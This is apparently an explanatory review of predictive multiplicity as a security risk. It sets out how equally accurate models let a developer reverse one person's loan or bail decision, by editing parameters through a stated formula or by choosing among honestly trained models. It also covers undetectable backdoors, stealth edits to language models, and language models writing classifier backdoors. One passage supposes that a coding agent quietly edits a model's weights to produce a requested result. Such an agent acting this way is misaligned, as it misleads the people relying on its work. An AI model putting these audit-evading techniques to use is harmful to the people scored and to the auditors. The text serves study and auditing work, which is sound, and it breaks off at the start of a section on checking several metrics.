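# Predictive multiplicity as a security risk: hidden manipulation of single predictions

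## Why equal accuracy leaves single predictions open to manipulation

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with nearly equal performance give different predictions for the same input. A bank may train two credit models that are right equally often, but one approves an applicant whom the other rejects. Most research treats this as a problem of arbitrariness, since the loan then depends on a choice of model that had nothing to do with the applicant. It is also a security problem, because someone who controls the model and has an interest in that one loan can look for a version that decides it their way and still report accuracy as good as an honest developer's.

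The models are mostly classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A binary classifier takes a description x of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a probability f(x) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. A decision threshold, often 0.5, turns the probability into a yes or a no. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The simplest loss is the share of wrong decisions. The Brier score is a finer measure, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Because a flexible model can memorise its training cases, developers measure performance on test data held out of training.

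Hsu and Calmon (2022) point out in *Rashomon Capacity* that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same prediction but lead to opposite decisions, because the threshold lies between them. A manipulator whose target has a score near the threshold therefore needs to make only a very small change.

### The Rashomon set and two measures of disagreement

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described a "Rashomon effect", named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. In one of his experiments, which Hsu and Calmon recount, he retrained a neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

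The Rashomon set contains all the models that count as equally good for a task. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, define it around a reference model, which stands for the model that an analyst with no stake in any one case would have chosen. If L* is the reference model's loss on held-out data, a model f belongs to the set when

L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

The tolerance ε is how much worse than the reference model a model may score and still count as equally good. Many other papers add the tolerance where Chou and colleagues multiply by it, and their condition is

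L(f) ≤ L* + ε

The difference between a relative and an additive tolerance can be large. With a reference Brier score of 0.20, a relative tolerance of 1% admits models up to 0.202, while an additive tolerance of 0.01 admits models up to 0.21, which is five times the slack. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) uses both forms. It defines the set additively in terms of loss, then builds it for nine credit-risk datasets with a 5% relative tolerance on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, argues for a wider definition that allows several performance measures, each with its own tolerance, and includes models trained on differently processed data. Much earlier work held the dataset or the type of model fixed. The wider definition is the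 right one for security, because a manipulator can use every choice that a developer is free to make.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the two standard measures of how much the models in the set disagree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction changes when the developer swaps the reference model f₀ for one other model in the set. In symbols, with n people and 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

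ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Ambiguity and discrepancy differ only in where they take the maximum over models. Ambiguity allows a different model for each person, while discrepancy requires a single model to produce all the changes. A manipulator with one target needs only one model that gives the desired prediction for that person, so ambiguity measures exposure to this manipulation, and a low discrepancy does not rule it out.

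A toy example from the same paper shows how much discrepancy and ambiguity can differ, even with no tolerance. It has 25 points at each corner of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the labels, so the best linear classifiers get one corner wrong and reach 75% accuracy. There are four such classifiers, one for each corner. Any two of them disagree on 50 of the 100 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. Every point gets conflicting predictions from some pair of them, so the ambiguity is 100%.

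Marx and colleagues then measured discrepancy and ambiguity on real data, including records of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida (the COMPAS dataset, named after the county's risk-scoring tool). Their reference model, a linear classifier that predicts rearrest, was wrong on 32.7% of training cases and 33.4% of test cases. Among linear classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. At the same tolerance, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across eight recidivism datasets.

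The method Marx and colleagues use to compute ambiguity can also be used to manipulate a single prediction. For each person, an optimisation program searches for the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. The person counts as ambiguous if the classifier's error is within the tolerance. For one person examined in the paper, the resulting classifier had the same reported error as the reference model, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, and its predictions differed from the reference model's in 0.0% of test cases. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with varying settings, they measured much lower values, with an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An ambiguity figure from a sample of models is therefore a lower bound on what a targeted search could find.

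Those results concern simple models on a small, noisy dataset, and a newer study of a system in real use found less disagreement between models. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. From 17,542 releases they built 78 scoring models of similar accuracy, at an additive tolerance of 0.01, and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of those people, and two models drawn at random agreed on a given person 91% of the time. Disagreement clustered near the decision boundary. Singh and Castillo suggest that two extra requirements may explain part of the agreement. Every model had to have similar error rates across demographic groups and had to lower a prisoner's score in response to progress in rehabilitation.

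This is reassuring about arbitrariness but less so about manipulation, because a manipulator does not draw models at random. Two random models disagree on about 9% of people, but the 78 models together give conflicting results for about 30%, and a developer who wanted a particular result for one of those people could have deployed a model that gives it. The 78 models also came from a search for small gaps in error rates between groups, not for ways to reverse anyone's result. A search aimed at reversing a particular person's result would presumably succeed more often, though the same requirements would constrain it.

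Some confident predictions are exposed too, not only borderline ones. In the supplement to their paper, Hsu and Calmon describe training 1,000 neural networks on COMPAS data with different random seeds and keeping those with a loss below 0.685, where the lowest was 0.68. Among the people with the widest spread of scores was a 49-year-old with two prior offences, to whom the retained networks gave scores from 0.27 to 0.89. Hsu and Calmon picked these people for their spread, so the cases are little evidence about the typical defendant, but they show that models with nearly equal loss can give the same person a confident yes and a confident no.

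Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* that counting near-optimal models is not a way to gauge the danger. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on tabular and image data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks in the Rashomon set but more disagreement among them. Varying the order of the training data, or the random switching-off of units during training, tended to leave larger sets whose members mostly agreed.

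### Why an average hides one case

Accuracy and the Brier score are averages over many cases, and any measurement of them from a finite test set carries sampling error. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of 10,000 test cases. Another random sample of 10,000 would give a slightly different figure, and the standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points. Reversing one decision moves the measured accuracy by 1/10,000, or 0.01 points. That is a thirtieth of the standard error, and the movement can be upwards if the original decision was wrong.

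Using a smaller test set does not fix the accuracy check. With n test cases, one reversal changes accuracy by 1/n, which is larger in a small set, but the standard error also grows, in proportion to 1/√n. At 90% accuracy, the change from a single reversal exceeds the standard error only if the test set has 11 cases or fewer.

The Brier score depends on the size of a change as well as its direction, but the result is similar. If a person's true outcome is 0 and their predicted probability is moved from 0.4 to 0.6, across the threshold, their squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36, and the mean over 10,000 cases rises by 0.00002. For a reference model with a Brier score of 0.10, that is a relative increase of 0.02%, so a tolerance of 1% would allow fifty such changes.

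All of this assumes that the target is in the test set. If the target is not, the manipulation need not change the measured performance at all, and Chou and colleagues call this case trivial for the manipulator. It is also the usual case, since someone who applies for a loan next month, for example, was not in last year's test data.

Sampling error does not always hide a reversed decision. An auditor with a trustworthy reference model could run it and the suspect model on the same cases and list every difference, which would expose the reversal without any statistics. But the auditor would need a reference model that the manipulator did not supply, and would have to think of including the target among the cases. Even then, a difference would be weak evidence of manipulation, because equally accurate models that no one has manipulated often give different predictions for the same person.

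A tighter tolerance does not necessarily help either. Hsu and Calmon's supplement gives an example with 1,000 samples and an error rate limit of ε = 0.001, which allows a model to get one sample wrong. If the developer can choose from a rich enough family of models, then for each of the 1,000 people there may be a model that misclassifies only that person. Each of these models is 99.9% accurate. The ambiguity is 100%, because for each person, at least one allowed model reverses the label. But each model differs from an error-free model in only one prediction, so the discrepancy is 0.1%. A family of small linear models could not be rich enough for this, but large modern models come much closer.

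In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the related example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on a held-out sample. A random sample consists mostly of common inputs, so the check is likely to miss misbehaviour on rare ones. If one in a million of the bank's cases has been tampered with, a test on 10,000 random cases has about a 99% chance of including none of them.

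### Choosing a model and planting a backdoor

Researchers long saw multiplicity mainly as a source of unfairness or as an opportunity. If many models are equally accurate, a developer can pick a fairer or simpler one without losing accuracy. That freedom also creates a security risk. Hsu and Calmon briefly note in their supplement that a malicious designer could change the scores for a sample without any detectable change in performance, either by carefully selecting a specific model or by planting an undetectable backdoor. For the backdoor, they cite Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose work had appeared the same year.

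The remark went undeveloped for some time. Ganesh and colleagues include a section on using multiplicity to get around regulation, but the studies they cite there mostly concern developers who search for a model with a flattering fairness score or a convenient explanation. Chou and colleagues focused on single predictions and divided the first route into hard manipulation, which edits a trained model's parameters, and soft manipulation, which trains many plausible models honestly and keeps one that gives the desired result. Cavus applies the idea to calibration, the routine adjustment that matches predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, and argues that the choice of adjustment alone can steer contested decisions.

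Chou and colleagues accept that where nobody requires disclosure, a dishonest firm doesn't need this kind of manipulation, because it can lie about what its model predicted. They are concerned with settings where a regulator or a court can demand documents or test the model, and where false statements carry penalties. In those settings, it is worth some effort for the firm to find a real model that gives the answer it wants.

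A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets its owner change a model's output on inputs of their choice. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use an example to distinguish backdoors from manipulated predictions about particular people. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) commissions a model to screen tax filings for fraud. A human auditor reviews the filings it flags, and the rest pass without review. Eve, the supplier, delivers a model that classifies 90% of randomly sampled filings correctly but contains one of two hidden features.

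With the first, Eve compiles two secret lists, one of favoured people and one of disfavoured people. The model always passes the filings of the favoured and sends the disfavoured to an auditor with high probability. Eve must choose the names before delivery. The people on the lists file their taxes as usual and receive the result that Eve arranged. Anyone who submits a listed person's filing to the model will see that result, but it looks like any other prediction, and about one prediction in ten is wrong anyway.

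With the second, Eve builds a mechanism into the model that lets any filing be classified as honest after a small change, perhaps writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street". Such a change is called a trigger, and finding the right one for a given filing requires a secret backdoor key that only Eve holds. She needs no list of customers in advance and can sell the service for years to people she had never heard of when she built the model. However, each customer must alter their filing.

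Selecting or editing a model to affect a known target resembles the secret list in that the manipulator must know the case, or at least its features, when the model is finalized. A backdoor removes that limit but is more complicated to build. For example, it may require hiding a digital signature check inside the model. Both methods are possible because a model can perform well on average and still be manipulated on single cases. A backdoored model is as accurate as a clean one on ordinary filings, so it belongs to the Rashomon set, but it differs from the clean one on inputs that ordinary test data almost never contain.

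### Levels of access and kinds of undetectability

Whether anyone can discover such tampering depends first on what they may inspect. With black-box access, they can query a model and see its outputs, but not its parameters. With white-box access, they have the model's full description, including all its parameters. In much of the security literature, these terms describe an attacker's access, but in work on undetectable backdoors they describe the access of the person looking for a backdoor. Chou and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for audits that also require the training code and data. These record how the developer made the model and can expose things that the finished parameters cannot.

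Detection also depends on how much computing power the inspector has. Cryptographers measure detectability with a guessing game. Someone runs either an honest training procedure or a tampered one, and a detection algorithm must say which one produced the resulting model. The algorithm's advantage is the rate at which it answers "tampered" for tampered models minus the rate at which it does so for clean ones. An advantage of 0 means it does no better than blind guessing, and an advantage of 1 means it is always right.

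A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible time can tell the tampered model from a clean one, given a stated hardness assumption. Formally, a feasible running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, and the algorithm's advantage over random guessing must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. The hardness assumption is a conjecture that some mathematical problem, typically one that cryptography already relies on, has no fast solution, so the guarantee no longer holds if someone finds one.

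The definition applies to both black-box and white-box access. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build a backdoor for the black-box case, where nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the inspector can read every weight and still cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no algorithm, however much computing power it has, can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a small stated advantage. A detector's advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of models that honest and tampered training produce. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to any one set of outcomes. If it is 0.01 and a model is equally likely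 to be honest or tampered, a detector will be right at most 50.5% of the time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a class of deep networks, against an inspector with white-box access.

Statistical undetectability is stronger than computational undetectability in that it holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. But the inspector's advantage in detecting the backdoor need not be negligible. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, it depends on the dimensions of the network's first layer, and some shapes leave the inspector a chance of success. Their backdoor also still needs a hardness assumption to stop people without the key from working out how to do what it allows its owner to do.

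Both definitions compare a tampered training procedure with an honest one, so they largely fail to cover a developer who trains many models honestly and keeps the one that gives the prediction they want. An inspector with any amount of access or computing power would find no tampering in that model's parameters, because an honest training run produced them. Any surviving evidence is in the record of the models the developer discarded.

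## Editing a trained model to change one person's result

Hard manipulation edits a trained model's parameters to change the target's prediction while leaving the others unchanged. Chou and colleagues prove that this is possible in a large enough model for anyone in the data used to evaluate the model, and their proof gives the formula for the edit.

### The theorem and its proof

Their result, Theorem 4.1, covers models of the form

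f(x) = ψ(θ·φ(x))

The model computes a vector φ(x), a list of numbers, from a person's description x, and it has a list of weights θ of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a raw score θ·φ(x). A strictly increasing function ψ turns the raw score into the prediction. Usually the raw score is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), and ψ converts it into the probability p.

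Many common models have this form. In a neural network, φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and θ holds the final weights. In an ensemble of decision trees, each tree sorts the person into one of its end points, called leaves, and each leaf has a number. The vector φ(x) has one entry per leaf, equal to 1 if the person is in that leaf and 0 otherwise. The raw score is the sum of the numbers on that person's leaves.

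The manipulator replaces θ with θ + d and leaves φ alone, which shifts each person's raw score by d·φ(x). Call the people whose predictions count towards the reported performance the scored people. To move the target x by an amount Δ and nobody else, the edit d must satisfy

d·φ(x) = Δ, and d·φ(x′) = 0 for every other scored person x′

Such an edit exists for every scored person if and only if the scored people's distinct vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any edit changes the scores of people with identical vectors by the same amount.

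Suppose first that the vectors are independent. Split φ(x) into a part that weighted sums of the other vectors can reproduce and a remainder w at right angles to all of them. Independence guarantees that w is not zero. Because of the right angles, w·φ(x′) = 0 for everyone else, while w·φ(x) = ||w||², the squared length of w. The edit

d = Δw/||w||²

therefore moves the target by exactly Δ and leaves every other scored person in place. Since Δ can be any number, the target's prediction can take any value that ψ can produce.

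If the vectors are dependent, some person's φ(x) equals a weighted sum Σ b φ(x′) of the others. An edit that keeps the others' results fixed has d·φ(x′) = 0 for each of them, so d·φ(x) = Σ b (d·φ(x′)) = 0, and this person's result cannot change either. A dependence protects only the people whose vectors are part of it, and the manipulator can still change the result of anyone else.

### A worked example

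Take three scored loan applicants and a model with weights θ = (0.5, −1, −0.5).

| Applicant | φ(x) | Log-odds before | Log-odds after adding (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | (1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Carol | (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Carol is the target. Weighted sums of Ann's and Ben's vectors can produce any vector whose third entry is zero, so the remainder of Carol's vector is w = (0, 0, 1), with squared length 1. For a shift of Δ = 2, the formula gives d = (0, 0, 2). Carol's predicted probability of repaying rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which changes her rejection to an approval.

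The edit fails if there is a fourth scored applicant, Dan, at (1, 0, 1). Carol's vector would then equal Ben's plus Dan's minus Ann's, so any edit that leaves those three predictions unchanged also leaves Carol's unchanged. Adding (0, 0, 2) would raise Dan's probability from 0.50 to 0.88. Four vectors with three entries each can never be linearly independent, but a larger model avoids this problem. If each vector had a fourth entry, equal to 1 for Dan and 0 for the others, the edit (0, 0, 2, −2) would change Carol's log-odds by 2 and Dan's by 2 − 2 = 0. The theorem therefore requires a large model, with at least as many editable weights as distinct vectors to control.

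The edit must also keep the model inside the Rashomon set. If Carol's true label is 0, her squared error rises from 0.07 to 0.53, an increase of 0.46. Suppose the reference model and the unedited model both have a Brier score of 0.2. With 2,000 scored people, the edit raises the score by 0.00023, or about 0.1% of the reference score. With 200 people, it raises the score by 0.0023, which is over 1% and exceeds a 1% tolerance. The manipulator could still approve Carol in the 200-person case by raising her probability to only about 0.68. If her true label is 1, the edit improves the Brier score regardless of the number of people.

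### The experiment on four datasets

Chou and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS and three other public datasets. HELOC contains about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, German credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, and Adult contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Chou and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and treated the people in the validation set as the ones being scored.

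For each dataset, Chou and colleagues trained 72 models with different settings in LightGBM, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees. They used the model with the best cross-validated loss as the reference. Depending on the dataset, between 39 and 65 models had a validation Brier score within 1% of the reference's. From these they chose a starting model that met the independence condition, or in one case nearly met it.

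For each person in the validation set, the researchers computed the smallest change in leaf values that would move the prediction across the 0.5 threshold, to 0.9 for people who started below it and to 0.1 for people who started above it. The change had to leave all other training and validation predictions the same, except those of people who shared every leaf with the target. If the full change would have taken the model out of the Rashomon set, they moved the prediction only part of the way. They then edited the actual model for 40 random targets per dataset, which confirmed the calculations.

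| Dataset | Scored people | Leaves in the model | Distinct vectors | Decisions reversible | Could reach 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 2,000 | 12,748 | 7,545 | all | 99.9% |
| COMPAS | 1,055 | 616,100 | 2,164 | all | 91% |
| Adult | 9,768 | 208,915 | 39,029 | all but one | 99.9% |
| German credit | 200 | 19,061 | 800 | all | 30% |

The one exception, in Adult, is a real case of the problem Dan causes in the example. Checking independence for so many people is slow, so Chou and colleagues accepted a model in which 39,028 of the 39,029 vectors were independent.

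They attribute the low figure for German credit to the dataset's small size, and the arithmetic supports this. At a Brier score of 0.2, a 1% tolerance over 200 people allows the total squared error to grow by 0.4, but moving someone like Carol from 0.27 to 0.9, away from her true label, would add 0.74. A small validation set limits how far the manipulator can push a prediction, but in this experiment it did not prevent the manipulator from reversing the decision about an individual.

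The small number of distinct vectors probably explains the 91% for COMPAS. Size doesn't, since the same calculation allows a total of about 2.1 there. The training and validation data hold about 4,200 defendants but only 2,164 distinct vectors, because the dataset has few features and many defendants share the same values for all of them. An edit therefore often changes several people's results at once, and each scored person among them adds to that total. A manipulator who wants to favour one defendant may also have to favour everyone with identical feature values.

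The models are also unusually large. The one for COMPAS has 24,000 trees and 616,100 leaves for about 3,200 training cases. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that hard manipulation can produce implausibly large model files, which is one reason an inspector with the file and the training code could catch it. But a real manipulator would not need to keep every other prediction exactly the same, and could use a smaller model by letting some change slightly. Chou and colleagues relaxed this requirement when they edited a model to shift an estimate of climate change's effect on wildfires.

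### People outside the scored data

The main limit of the theorem is that it protects only the people on the manipulator's list. Anyone else's raw score moves by

d·φ(x) = Δ(w·φ(x))/||w||²

If Dan applies for a loan after the developer has evaluated the model, Carol's edit raises his prediction from 0.50 to 0.88 and the reported performance does not reflect the change. In a tree ensemble, the edit can affect any new applicant who falls in a changed leaf, and the smallest edit tends to make small changes to many leaves. The side effects are larger when the target closely resembles a combination of other people, because w is then short and the edit must be large.

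The method forces the validation data to show no side effects, so their absence there is no evidence about new applicants. A manipulator can reduce the side effects by adding more people to the list. This requires only their features, not their outcomes, because the conditions on d don't involve labels. But each new distinct feature vector uses up some of the model's capacity. An auditor with a fresh sample would notice the side effects only if they were large enough to stand out from sampling error.

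Face recognition offers some evidence that the side effects on unseen people can be very small. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, edited a model so that it failed to recognise one chosen person. The model, an implementation of FaceNet, turns each photo into a vector of 512 numbers and declares a match when the angle between two vectors is small enough. Photos of one person form a narrow cone of vectors. Zehavi and colleagues took the average direction v of the target's cone, scaled to length 1, and multiplied the model's last weight matrix by

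I − vvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The product deletes whatever part of a vector lies along v. For the target, this removes what the photos have in common and leaves only their differences, which point in all directions, so two photos of the target no longer match. Other people's cones are almost perpendicular to v, as directions in a 512-dimensional space usually are, and lose almost nothing.

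When Zehavi and colleagues did this to ten celebrities, one at a time, the model failed to match between 97.02% and 98.31% of the pairs of photos of the same celebrity. In runs with randomly chosen targets, average accuracy on a standard benchmark of other faces fell from 99.35% to 99.32%. The edit needed photos only of the target, so the benchmark result is a fair test of side effects on other people. With all ten celebrities hidden in a single model, accuracy was still 98.87%. A related projection made the model match photos of Morgan Freeman with photos of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time.

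The result does not carry over directly to loans or bail. Face recognition models are trained to give different people's faces very different vectors, but a credit model gives similar applicants similar vectors. An edit that changes one applicant's result is therefore most likely to also change the results of applicants similar to them.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) pursue much the same effect in face recognition, but for a benign purpose. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, they want a model to stop linking photos of people who have asked to be forgotten. Deleting those people's photos and retraining does not work, because a good face model also recognises people it never saw in training. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on some of each person's photos so that photos from other occasions no longer match either, while aiming to keep everyone else recognisable. A model's failure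 to recognise a particular person therefore does not prove sabotage, since the developer may have been honouring a privacy request.

For language models, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, reduce side effects with a different kind of edit. They point out that some well-known editing methods act linearly on the model's internal features, so each edit disturbs the features of every input. Their own method replaces one neuron with a detector that stays near zero unless the input's features lie close to those of a chosen prompt. They prove that a randomly drawn prompt activates the detector with probability at most

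2^(−(1+n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the features, a measure of how easily a flat boundary separates one random input from another. If n is 19, for example, the bound is about 0.1%. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits from each of two datasets in three language models. With the detector in a middle or late layer, almost no other prompt in the data set it off. In early layers, where the intrinsic dimension is lower, the edits were less selective.

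Someone manipulating a neural network that scores people could presumably use such a detector, which would leave most other people's scores unchanged. However, the bound applies to randomly drawn inputs, so it provides little assurance for a person who closely resembles the target.

### The same operation as a measuring tool

In 2022, Hsu and Calmon had already used edits to single predictions for an innocent purpose. They wanted to know how widely a person's score can vary across the Rashomon set, and retraining a network many times is a slow way to find the extremes. Their adversarial weight perturbation searches for them directly. For a person x and a class k, it solves

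maximise [h_θ(x)]_k subject to L(h_θ) ≤ L_base + ε

where h_θ(x) lists the model's scores for each class, θ now stands for all the network's weights, and L_base is the loss of the trained model at the start. The procedure computes which small change in the weights would raise the person's score fastest, takes a step in that direction, and measures the loss again. It repeats this until the score passes 0.9 or the loss exceeds the tolerance, which is nearly the stopping rule that Chou and colleagues later used. One run per class gives the extremes for that person. Hsu and Calmon then condense them into a number they call Rashomon Capacity, which is 1 if all the models give the person the same scores and equals the number of classes if, for each class, some model is certain of it.

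Hsu and Calmon's supplement describes a version that changes only a network's final weights. It fits a logistic regression to the last-layer features and adds a multiple of the target's feature vector to each update. This is the setting of Theorem 4.1, with φ fixed and θ free. But Hsu and Calmon limit only the average loss, so other people's predictions can change, whereas Chou and colleagues keep each of those predictions fixed.

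The looser rule works in models that are too small for the theorem. Hsu and Calmon's networks for COMPAS had 200 units per layer, so someone editing only the final weights could independently control the scores of about 200 distinct vectors, far fewer than the number of defendants in the dataset. Weight perturbation can still move a target's score in such a network, but the score may not cross the threshold before the loss reaches its allowed limit. In their experiments, weight perturbation found a wider spread of scores than training 100 networks from different random starting points. They warn that running it for every person in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, but a manipulator with one target needs only one run.

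Two simpler approaches worked badly. Hsu and Calmon retrained models after giving one person the wrong label, but the scores hardly varied because one label has so little effect on the total loss. They also moved every weight up or down by 0.0001, choosing whichever direction would move the person's score. This usually raised the loss so much that the model left the Rashomon set. Moving one prediction without harming average performance requires targeting the edit at that person and checking the loss along the way.

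### From handmade edits to automated ones

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a pre-trained model by editing some of its parameters by hand, which had seemed impractical because networks have so many. The attack used 50 to 250 sample inputs and did not need the original training data. It took minutes for standard networks and about an hour for a more complex one. These backdoors respond to a trigger in the input, so they don't single out a person as the edits of Zehavi and colleagues do, but they showed that someone who has only downloaded a model can change its behaviour and keep most of its accuracy.

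By 2026, a person could edit a network without understanding it. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave general-purpose language models the weights of a trained classifier and a plain-language description of the backdoor they wanted. The language models could not use the task's data, run the classifier or compute gradients. All five language models tested succeeded on the simplest of three classifiers, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues did not test edits aimed at one person's result. Such edits are arguably easier for an AI agent that can run code, since Theorem 4.1 reduces the task to solving a set of linear equations.

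Chou and colleagues also suggest that the manipulation could happen without anyone intending it. A developer might ask a coding agent for a certain result and not read its code closely, and the agent might produce that result by editing the model's parameters.

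## Choosing among honestly trained models

Soft manipulation involves no editing, only a choice among trained models. In the notation of Chou and colleagues, the manipulator runs training procedures A₁, …, Aₘ on the same data D and reports

f = Aₖ(D)

where k is any procedure whose model lies in the Rashomon set and decides the target's case as the manipulator wants.

The procedures can differ wherever a developer has a free choice. In preparing the data, the developer may drop people with missing values or remove one of two features that carry nearly the same information. The developer then picks a model family, such as tree ensembles or neural networks, and its hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees. The random seed determines the random steps in training, and a calibration method may adjust the finished model's probabilities. After training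 all the variants, the manipulator discards those outside the tolerance, checks the target's prediction from each remaining model, and keeps a model that puts the target on the desired side of the threshold.

Suppose the reference model has a Brier score of 0.200 and gives a loan applicant a 0.46 probability of repaying, just short of approval. A 1% tolerance allows scores up to 0.202. A loan officer who wants to approve the applicant first tries removing two redundant features. That model scores 0.201 but lowers the probability to 0.44. A random forest raises it to 0.57 but scores 0.206, which is above the limit. Retraining the original model with a new seed and a different calibration gives a score of 0.2015 and a probability of 0.52. The officer chooses this model and can document it without making a false statement.

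Researchers had already named several related practices. Fairwashing, a term from 2019, means making an unfair model look fair, for instance by searching for a simple explanation of its decisions that seems unbiased. X-hacking means searching through many models for one whose explanation supports a desired conclusion. D-hacking means searching for a model that does well on a discrimination test without being less discriminatory in use. Ganesh and colleagues describe such practices as "hacking" a metric, and note that a developer can do the same unintentionally by overfitting to the metric. These practices mostly improve what a developer can report about a model as a whole, so an auditor can sometimes expose them by measuring again on fresh data. That check may fail when the aim is to change one person's result, because there may be no inflated figure to detect.

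### How many decisions a search can reverse

To measure how often such a search succeeds, Chou and colleagues simulated both an honest analyst and a manipulator on the four datasets they had used for hard manipulation. Both used models from six families: three types of boosted tree ensemble (LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost), random forests, multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks), and TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained to make predictions from tables. Both could leave a model uncalibrated or calibrate it with one of three standard methods, fitted on a fifth of the training data.

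The honest analyst tried 30 random configurations of each family except TabPFN, under all four calibration options, for a total of 600 candidates. TabPFN has few settings, so the analyst ran each combination once, without calibration. The candidate with the lowest Brier score on the validation set became the reference model.

The manipulator searched more widely, trying 450 configurations of each of the five families and running every TabPFN setting with three seeds. The manipulator also retrained each family's best honest model 20 times, changing only the seed. These searches produced between 2,398 and 2,782 fits per dataset, most of them scored under all four calibration options.

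The validation set determined which models were within the tolerance, and the people in a separate test set served as targets. Reach is the share of those people for whom at least one model in the manipulator's Rashomon set reverses the decision. The table shows reach at three tolerances, with the number of qualifying models in brackets.

| Dataset | People tested | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
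| HELOC | 1,899 | 61.9% (1,972) | 12.8% (56) | 0% (0) |
| COMPAS | 563 | 75.8% (1,405) | 38.4% (275) | 25.4% (30) |
| Adult | 9,761 | 18.3% (700) | 4.6% (90) | 1.7% (8) |
| German credit | 200 | 68.5% (294) | 48.5% (26) | 41.5% (12) |

The search is much weaker than direct editing. At the same 1% tolerance, soft manipulation failed for more than half the people in every dataset, while hard manipulation, in models large enough for Theorem 4.1 to apply, could reverse all but one of the scored decisions. The zero for HELOC at 0.1% means only that none of the manipulator's models came that close to the reference model, and a larger search might find some that do.

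Reach is easy to misread because it pools many models. The 12.8% for HELOC combines the reversals from 56 models, each of which may reverse different people's decisions. If each of the 56 independently reversed a random 1% of decisions, 43% of people (1 − 0.99⁵⁶) would have their decision reversed by at least one model. Real models tend to reverse the decisions of the same borderline people, so reach grows more slowly, but adding models can never lower it.

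By contrast, the average agreement between two models stayed stable when Singh and Castillo drew smaller pools of 5 to 25 models. Their prison models agreed with each other 91% of the time. A manipulator with two targets would need a single model that reverses both decisions, and reach also does not show how often that happens.

Small datasets also seem to inflate reach. At a 1% tolerance, reach falls steadily as dataset size increases, from 48.5% in German credit, the smallest dataset, to 4.6% in Adult, the largest. The number of models cannot explain this, since German credit has the highest reach but the fewest models.

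Sampling effects probably contribute to the 48.5% figure. With only 600 people in the training set, small differences in training are likely to produce larger differences between models than they would with more data. The validation set has only 200 people, so chance strongly affects which models qualify. At a Brier score of 0.2, one prediction that moves from 0.3 to 0.7 in the wrong direction uses up the entire 1% allowance, so a few lucky predictions can bring a worse model into the set. The test set is also small, which gives the 48.5% a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A bank with millions of past loans should have less room to manipulate than that figure suggests, but the four datasets can't show how much less because they differ in subject as well as size.

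### Checking more than one metric

An auditor could demand that a model match the reference on several measures of performance. Chou and colleagues tested this by adding four requirements, all checked on the validation set.

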